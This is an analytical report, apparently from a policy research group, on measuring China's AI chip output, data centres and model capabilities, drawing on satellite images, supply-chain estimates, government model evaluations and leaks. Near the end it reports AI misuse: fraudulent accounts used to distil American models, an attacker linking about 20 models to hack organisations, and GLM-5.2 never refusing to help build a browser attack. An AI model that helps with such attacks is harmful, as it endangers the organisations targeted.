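
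The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than operations. They can also show when a company has overstated its progress. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

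A similar check would be useful for the Envision Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) gives the developer's figures of 2 gigawatts of planned capacity and support for a million AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* puts the first stage at 120 megawatts. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 120 megawatts would run 80,000 chips, so the million-chip figure seems to refer to the completed campus.

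The images take time to collect and interpret. Horinger's third AI building was unfinished on 12 May 2026 and running on 18 August, so it could have started at any point in those three months. Epoch AI published its analysis 80 days later, on 6 November. These delays are probably acceptable for tracking a site that takes about two years to build, but they are much too long for a government that wants to know whether a rival has begun a large training run.

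A country that wanted to defeat this method would spread its chips across many sites. China had 633 large data centres in 2023, according to Hanso (2025), and few of them would stand out from above. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Some designs, such as Amazon's standard buildings, also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Each of these Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, although this gets harder as chips use more power.

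Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Horinger holds only about 3% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated China had at the end of 2025. Adding up sites therefore gives only a minimum for China's compute, and so far that minimum is rather low.

### From wafers to finished chips

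Analysts can also estimate China's output from what goes into its factories. A chipmaker prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Huawei's 910B uses one large die, and the 910C uses two. Both also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another so that data can move in and out quickly. The scarcer input limits production:

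chips = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The wafer side of this formula is hard to estimate. A standard wafer fits about 80 of the dies used in the 910C. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts the capacity of SMIC's advanced production lines at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Suppose SMIC gave 5% of that capacity to Huawei's AI chips for a year. It would make enough dies for about 216,000 Ascend 910Cs at a yield of 20%, or about 650,000 at a yield of 60%. SMIC doesn't publish its yield or the share of wafers it gives Huawei, and it could change that share quickly.

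Memory has been easier to estimate. Patel and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls on HBM in December 2024 and the date they took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025 and CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

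The HBM shortage made Huawei's output easier to estimate for a while. Analysts didn't need to know SMIC's yield if memory was going to run out first, and most of the memory had come from one South Korean company. Denial improved visibility in this case, though smuggled stacks and uncertainty about the stockpile kept the estimate imprecise.

Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. But in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million that year, in line with what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected. Half of these are a new chip, the 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. The other 750,000 use HBM. Epoch AI attributes 430,000 of them to the old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, 240,000 to Chinese HBM, and 80,000 to further smuggling.

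The estimated limit on chips with HBM was fairly accurate, but Huawei designed a chip that avoided the limit. The redesign had drawbacks, since the 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth and about half the H100's arithmetic performance. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so the two forecasts aren't independent checks on each other. The great advantage of these forecasts is speed. Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so someone who could see CXMT's production line would know about Huawei's chips before they were finished. Huawei could defeat the method by hiding stockpiles, or by moving production into factories that outsiders haven't connected with it. Patel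 and colleagues describe an expanding network of shell companies around the factories Huawei is building.

### Taking chips apart

In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without saying who had made its processor. The Canadian company TechInsights took one apart and examined the chip under microscopes. Within about a week it concluded that SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process, more advanced than American officials had hoped the controls would allow. "7-nanometre" is a label for a generation of chipmaking, which engineers can recognise from the size and spacing of a chip's features. They can often identify the manufacturer the same way.

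This kind of evidence is close to conclusive about the chip examined, but it gives no quantities. Examining one phone could not show how many of SMIC's dies worked or how many it could make in a year, and most of the later argument has been about those quantities.

Teardowns of Huawei's AI chips revealed a foreign supply that estimates based on Chinese factories had missed. US rules barred TSMC from making these chips for Huawei, but a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis calls it a common misconception that the 910C is made in China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, using intermediaries to hide that it was the customer.

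TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, with some left over for breakages. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These would have needed roughly 2 million dies in all. An analyst with perfect information about SMIC could therefore still have missed most of Huawei's production.

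Teardowns can also come late. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei already had its stockpile by the time someone opened a 910C. AI chips are harder to get than phones because they go into data centres rather than shops, and China could make them even harder to get by keeping its best ones at home. The designers of the LineShine supercomputer didn't disclose who made its processor, which would be an obvious candidate for a teardown if anyone outside China could get one.

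A photograph can sometimes provide some of this evidence. In a picture that supposedly shows Huawei's 950PR chip, the memory is too far from the main dies to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI cites this distance and the chip's low memory bandwidth to argue that Huawei switched to slower memory.

### Why the estimates for 2025 differed fourfold

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department gave 200,000 chips as the maximum for the year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire compares this with a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. Patel and colleagues published their figure of 805,000 in September 2025, and Epoch AI settled on 800,000 a year later.

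In December 2025, McGuire considered a figure of 800,000 Huawei chips only as a deliberately aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. The analysis credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, although SemiAnalysis had already published the much higher figure. The lower estimate is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted for 2026 from Chinese memory alone, so it may come from a similar calculation. McGuire's main conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right, because even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

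Foreign parts probably explain much of the disagreement, since the 200,000 figure might have been about right for chips with only Chinese dies and memory. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few, or possibly none, of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues disagree. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs, though many of those chips could not be finished until memory was available. Confusing dies with finished chips can also double an estimate, since each 910C contains two dies.

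The official figure of 200,000 now looks much too low as a count of the chips Huawei could ship in 2025. The Horinger campus provides some support for this that doesn't come from factory estimates. Its cooling suggests that it has about 105,000 910Cs, more than half the official figure for the whole country, and at least two other Chinese sites are of similar size. The support is limited because Huawei may have made some of those chips in early 2026, and Cottier and Bye had to infer which model they were.

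The official figure may be a fair measure of China's independence but a poor measure of its compute. An assessment of whether the controls on chipmaking tools work should exclude the TSMC dies, but an estimate of what Chinese developers can train should include them, because a model runs equally well on a chip that Huawei obtained illegally.

### Customs records

Importing smuggled Nvidia chips is legal in China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, even if the exporter lied to the authorities elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison of customs records in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy just over 100,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the rest of the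 servers.

Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A Malaysian server that passes through Hong Kong can therefore create the same gap legally. The category also includes servers with no AI chips. Customs offices publish new figures within weeks, but China could end this kind of comparison by publishing less detail, as Russia did.

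Statistics on chips themselves are even more misleading, as Miller (2025) explains in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*. When a phone crosses a border, customs officers record the phone but not the chips inside. The United States reported $40 billion of chip imports in 2024, but Miller estimates that about another $50 billion entered inside other products. Chips also cross borders more than once, because factories often make them in one country and package them in another. Many American chip imports are American chips returning from Malaysia or Mexico. UN figures treat Hong Kong separately from the mainland, so a chip that reaches China through Hong Kong counts as an export twice.

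Sales records can miss smuggled parts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes how high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reached Huawei inside other chip packages that technically complied with the export rules. Workers in China then removed the memory and fitted it to Huawei's 910C processors. A customs record of these shipments would show ordinary chips.

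### Company accounts, orders and electricity

Company accounts helped analysts follow that memory trade. Patel and colleagues identified two Taiwanese companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, as suppliers of the packages. The companies' revenue returned to normal after the analysts exposed the shipments in 2025, so the analysts believe the shipments stopped. This evidence came quickly because listed Taiwanese companies report revenue every month. But revenue can fall for other reasons, and the drop wouldn't show whether another supplier had taken over.

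A seller's accounts may also be a poor guide to what hardware a country has. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's annual filing describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre market. That description covered Nvidia's own business, not smuggled or rented chips. It also didn't reliably predict legal sales, which picked up again later in 2026.

Huawei's accounts are less useful. Smaller Chinese chip designers have to disclose sales in a prospectus when they list their shares, but Huawei, the largest, belongs to its employees and has never listed. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Divided among 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each. At the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for one of the newer models, the 950DT, the same revenue would buy only 600,000 chips. Cheaper models could account for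 the difference, but without a price list nobody can turn Huawei's revenue into a chip count with much confidence.

Orders and public notices can reveal a data centre before it opens. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with a plan to install at least 160,000 950DTs. That would be about 80,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger. It would also use half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the cluster will probably take until at least 2027 to fill. State bodies often publish tenders, but a private company like DeepSeek doesn't need to, so analysts have to rely on unnamed sources. Buyers may also order more than they expect to receive when chips are scarce.

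Local governments also sometimes publish useful notices. Epoch AI dates the completion of the fourth building at Horinger from an official announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026, then allows three months to install the servers. Such notices confirm that a building exists and roughly when it was ready, but the authorities could stop publishing them without losing anything.

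Electricity records would be better than almost any of this evidence because they can show how much power a site receives, rather than how much heat it could remove. In May 2025, the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that xAI's Colossus data centre was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. FAS reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the same site, based on its cooling, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The utility's figure was far more precise, though it didn't show what the chips were doing.

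Epoch AI's published sources for Horinger include no electricity records. Even if China's grid companies released them, the records could omit much of the electricity used by a data centre with its own power plant. Envision says that more than 80% of the Galaxy Campus's power comes from directly connected renewable sources.

### If China no longer needed foreign suppliers

China is trying to make its own chips, memory and chipmaking machines. If it succeeded completely, some of these indicators would lose most of their value.

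| Indicator | What it shows best | Main weakness | Delay | With full self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Power capacity of large sites | Chip type, idle chips, small sites | Months | Power estimates survive, but compute is harder to infer |
| Factory inputs | Yearly chip output | Yield, stockpiles, new designs | Can run months ahead | Much weaker |
| Teardowns | Who made a chip, and how | No quantities | Days to years | Still work if outsiders can get the chips |
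| Customs data | Trade through other countries | Re-exports and hidden contents | Weeks to months | Almost no value for chips |
| Company accounts | Sellers' revenue | Huawei isn't listed | One to three months | Only Chinese accounts remain |
| Orders and notices | Planned sites | Plans change | Ahead of opening | Survive if China allows them |
| Electricity records | Power received | Few public records in China | Varies | Unaffected, where available |

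Factory estimates would probably lose the most accuracy. They now rely on memory from a few foreign companies, dies from TSMC and purchases of foreign equipment. Japanese makers of chipmaking machines still report their sales to China, and Patel and colleagues found that China accounted for well above 40% of revenue at many of the key suppliers. Once Chinese factories supplied one another, analysts would need to know SMIC's yield and CXMT's output directly, and both companies could keep those figures secret.

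This change has already begun with memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, while the foreign stockpile should run out in 2026. Huawei's output will then depend increasingly on a Chinese supplier that foreigners can't audit. Satellite estimates would become less certain, because analysts use Huawei's estimated output to work out which chips are in a building. They could still estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia draws 170 MW, but they would have less idea how much computing that power supports.

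## Testing Chinese models and reading what their developers disclose

An analyst who can't tell which chips are inside a Chinese data centre can still download many Chinese models and test them. American and British officials now do this regularly. The chip controls have hardly affected this kind of visibility, but it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models.

### From chips to capability

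Developers get very different results from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a Capabilities Index and estimates the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and scored 126. A version of DeepSeek's V3 from two years later took about a sixth as many and scored 137. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points. Models of the same age can differ even more in the computing they need. DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and scored almost the same, though Grok 3 took almost 90 times as many operations to train. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, so each use requires extra computing, which offsets some of DeepSeek's savings in training.

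Better training data also helps, and some of it can come from a competitor. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits from computing that someone else paid for. Lohn's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of this. Nobody outside those developers knows how much distillation helped them.

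The same number of chips can also produce models of very different quality, depending on how many go to serving users. In ChinaTalk's estimate of demand, serving users took more than three times as much compute as training.

### The argument over DeepSeek's chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at about $5.6 million. Some people took this as proof that Chinese companies no longer needed many chips, while others suspected DeepSeek of hiding how many it had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only 10,000 were H100s, with 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Together these would have about the computing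 power of 25,000 H100s, half of Wang's figure.

DeepSeek's account of the training run is plausible. If V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, as Epoch AI estimates, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second over the hours DeepSeek reported. That is about a third of an H800's peak speed at 16 bits, which a well-run training job can achieve. An average above the chip's peak would have meant that DeepSeek was understating its hours.

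But a believable training run doesn't show how many chips the company owned. The run would have used 2,048 chips for 57 days, and a company with 50,000 chips could easily have spared them. The $5.6 million also left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. DeepSeek's account of V3 and SemiAnalysis's account of its chips could therefore both be true.

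### How CAISI tests a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), conducts the US government's tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the office's new name and lists assessing adversaries' systems among its duties.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. They covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. On the scale CAISI uses, the formula is equivalent to:

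chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 Pro had an ability score of 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a score of 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked similar to American models that were only two months old.

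| Benchmark | Available to developers | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting tools in another programming language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |
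| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No | 46% | 79% |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on the two benchmarks CAISI counts as held out, meaning developers couldn't have trained on the questions, than on the well-known public tests. DeepSeek may have tuned the model for those public tests, but they are also easier, and two models that both score above 90% can't differ by much. The hacking challenges are public too, yet V4 Pro lagged further behind on them than on either held-out test.

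CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so one hacking benchmark and one set of puzzles made up two-fifths of the result for V4 Pro. It chose its tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad, but a different reasonable choice could have moved the answer by months.

In CAISI's next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model from the Beijing company Z.ai matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but much of the apparent gain probably comes from better hacking and a different set of tests. Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on every benchmark they shared, and the published results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract puzzles.

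For both models, CAISI downloaded the weights (the model's trained parameters) and ran them on rented Nvidia chips, so it did not have to send any questions to a Chinese company. It first reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores on those tests fell by 5 to 10%. Testers who don't know how to get the best out of a rival's model will underestimate it.

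The government has not always published what it found. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came out that September.

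### The gap in months

A gap in months usually means how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The estimates from 2026 range from about one month to eight.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
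| AISI, July | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July, caused the sharpest disagreement. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 calculated K3's lag behind the US frontier on two indexes, and one lag was more than three times the other. The index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 does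 well. Epoch AI's index adjusts for how hard each test is and includes difficult mathematics, where K3 trailed a seven-month-old American model.

Moonshot's choice of tests also favored K3. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of them on vision or agent tasks and none on hacking, biology or chemistry. American developers also choose tests that suit them. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and found that the developers' scores were about five percentage points higher. This gap did not differ to a statistically significant degree between American and Chinese developers.

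Some disagreements come from measuring different things. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. A lead of 2.7% can still represent several months of progress if the test has become too easy for the best models. Sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI showed the gap widening in May, while The Decoder pointed to Artificial Analysis figures that showed it staying roughly constant.

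The evidence for a real American lead is better on hacking, where a mistake might do the most harm. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. Chinese models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

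A week after K3's announcement, the two governments published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so a model several months behind can still be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

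In mid-2026, Chinese models seem to be about four to eight months behind American ones for most general purposes, and less in everyday programming. Officials preparing defences may care more about how long China will take to reach today's American level, which could be longer than the current gap. The forecaster scaling01 extended the trend in Epoch AI's index and expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026. Faster progress at Moonshot or Z.ai could cut that to about nine months. These forecasts assume that recent trends continue, but a trend driven partly by distillation might slow if American companies kept their best models to themselves.

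### What weights and technical reports reveal

Published weights show how large a model is and how its parts fit together. They don't show how much text the developer used or which chips it ran on, but the technical report that comes with the weights sometimes does. Two of these numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the computing used in training:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

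A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Most large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so the formula should include only the parameters active for a typical token.

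Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed that its LongCat 2.0 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and that it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. On average, about 48 billion parameters are active at a time. Cunningham's estimate is therefore:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an answer 33 times too high. The number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion, and using either end of that range would change the estimate by up to about 30%. The formula also leaves out some of the model's other calculations, failed experiments, and any computing that went into another company's model whose outputs Meituan might have used.

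Meituan said it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, but it did not name them. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes, so Cunningham infers that Meituan probably used the older 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip. If so, the run would have taken about 33 days. The account is consistent, but Meituan didn't publish the actual duration or how often the chips failed, so an outsider can't tell how efficient the run was. If the chips were 910Bs, 50,000 of them would equal only about 16,000 H100e, or less than 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made chips.

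Even a good estimate of training compute doesn't reveal which chips a developer used. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs could train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, and that the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could do it in about five. The compute estimate for K3 is also less certain than the one for LongCat, because Moonshot had not disclosed how many tokens it used and Cunningham assumed the same 35 trillion as Meituan. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but if Moonshot used twice as many tokens, the true figure would be twice as high.

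### Which developers still publish their weights

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all published weights for new models in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek released an updated version of its smaller V4 model at the end of July. Moonshot published K3's weights and technical report with a custom licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two more weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

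Alibaba has been less open with its largest models. Epoch AI lists the weights of Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3 model as public, but customers could use the much larger Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, only through Alibaba's service. ByteDance has generally kept its flagship models closed too. Selling access is an obvious motive, since a customer who can download a model has less reason to pay for it.

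The companies that publish have reasons to continue. Lohn argues that Chinese developers are competing for reach rather than for the best model, and a free model that companies can run on their own computers spreads quickly. DeepSeek's motives are less clear, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that people who follow Chinese AI have long puzzled over why its founder gives the work away. Z.ai's two-week delay over what strangers might do with its model suggests that such worries might eventually lead a company to stop publishing. Beijing could also order companies to stop, as it seems to have done with supercomputer results.

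Evaluators could still test a closed model by paying to use it, but they would learn less. The two institutes jointly tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than the others. The developer of a closed model could also monitor the evaluator's questions, block the evaluator, or change the model without telling anyone.

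### What testing misses

CAISI can test a model only after its developer releases it. Developers usually finish a model weeks or months before releasing it, so the tests measure what a Chinese company could do some time earlier. Anthropic's employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. Nobody publishes comparable dates for Chinese companies, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, perhaps by a month. If so, comparing release dates makes the American lead look smaller than it is.

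The estimates in the table could also all be too high, if a Chinese company has trained a much better model and told nobody. Limited chip supply restricts how far this could go, because a large secret training run would take computing away from paying customers. But it is still possible, since DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips.

Military systems are the largest gap in this evidence. China's armed forces have no reason to publish a model trained on classified data, and the public benchmarks don't cover targeting or electronic warfare. But the armed forces can use any open-weight model that a Chinese company releases, so CAISI's results give a minimum for what they have. Some of the business databases that American researchers once used to study the military's suppliers have been closed to foreigners since 2023, which makes it harder to find out how much more the military has.

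### A founder's leaked remarks

People at Chinese AI companies sometimes reveal information that isn't in their models' weights or reports. On 23 July 2026, an apparent transcript of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated on the Chinese internet. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang told the investors that a shortage of compute was the only thing keeping China's leading developers from catching up with American ones.

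DeepSeek's reaction is the best evidence that the document is genuine. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next fundraising round within days. The Low Down (2026), which published selected passages, described the document only as a purported transcript.

Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio against the chips' specifications and found it reasonable, since one Blackwell is equivalent to about three of Huawei's 910Cs or about five chips from its newer 950 series. For large training runs, however, Nvidia's advantage is closer to eight or ten to one.

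Cunningham also compared the chips' capacity with demand for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's revenue and prices imply that paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 chips could probably handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only the large V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the small one. The claim therefore fits the demand, but so would a larger fleet, or a smaller one with some Nvidia chips alongside it. The check is therefore better evidence that Liang was honest about the ratio than that the number of chips is right.

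The transcript doesn't settle whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek had said that V4 was optimised for them, and Reuters reported that they were used for some of its training, but Cunningham found no proof that they were used for the main training run. The transcript also doesn't end the older argument over DeepSeek's stock of chips. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, describes a fleet of 20,000 chips, but that number is of limited use without knowing which chips they are.

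Liang thought he was speaking in private, so he had less reason to tailor his remarks to Washington. But he was also asking for money, and investors are more likely to fund a company whose only problem is a lack of chips. Even if every number is right, 16,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to roughly 8,000 to 12,000 H100s, less than 0.5% of ChinaTalk's total for China. A leak like this can show how one important company uses its computing power, but it can't replace a national count, and Liang will presumably be more guarded in the future.

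### Banning Chinese customers

American developers can also learn from what Chinese users do with their models, but they have given up much of this information. OpenAI began blocking access to its developer services from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. An ordinary business account shows who the customer is, how much it uses the model and what for. From thousands of accounts, developers could learn a lot about which Chinese industries were adopting AI and where Chinese models fell short.

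The bans cause only part of the loss, because China's internet filters also block these services, as Lohn points out. Some Chinese users still get access with false names or through resellers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The company could see which abilities each developer was trying to copy. That is useful evidence about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as copyists.

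Independent tests can provide some support for accusations of distillation. In July a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggested that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's K3 model fit the charge. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with serious hacking, so training a model on their answers would do little to improve its hacking. But K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot didn't train it for that.

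Reports on misuse also show how Chinese hackers use AI models. Lohn describes an attacker in China who linked about 20 models, each with its own job, to break into real organisations. The models used ordinary methods but could try a great many of them. American officials know about this operation because the attacker used Anthropic's models, which left records on the company's computers.

A hacker who can't get an account with an American AI company can now use GLM-5.2 instead. When it came out, it was about four months behind the best American models at hacking, and in CAISI's tests it never refused to help develop an attack on a browser. Anyone can run it on their own machines, where neither Anthropic nor Z.ai can see their requests.

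## Export rules that restrict supply and still collect information

AI companies have to choose between stopping suspicious customers and continuing to watch them. Soldiers, police officers and export officials often face the same kind of choice, and some have formal procedures for making it. Recent US chip rules are meant to do some of both by allowing some trade on condition that the companies involved report it.

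### How other agencies weigh the loss

The US military calls its procedure for weighing this trade-off an intelligence gain/loss assessment. Before attacking a radio station or a computer server, planners consider what they are learning from the enemy's use of it, what the attack would achieve, and whether they could get the same result another way. Under the military's 2018 doctrine for cyberspace operations, commanders should do this before an attack whenever feasible. The decision gets harder when other agencies or allies are spying on the same target.

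In 2008, the CIA and the Pentagon disagreed over whether to shut down an extremist web forum, according to a Washington Post report two years later. The CIA and the Saudi government had set up the forum to uncover plots in Saudi Arabia, but American military officials became convinced that extremists were also using it to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq. The CIA objected that closing it would lose valuable intelligence, while the National Security Agency considered the shutdown a legitimate way to defend the troops. Military specialists took the forum down and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

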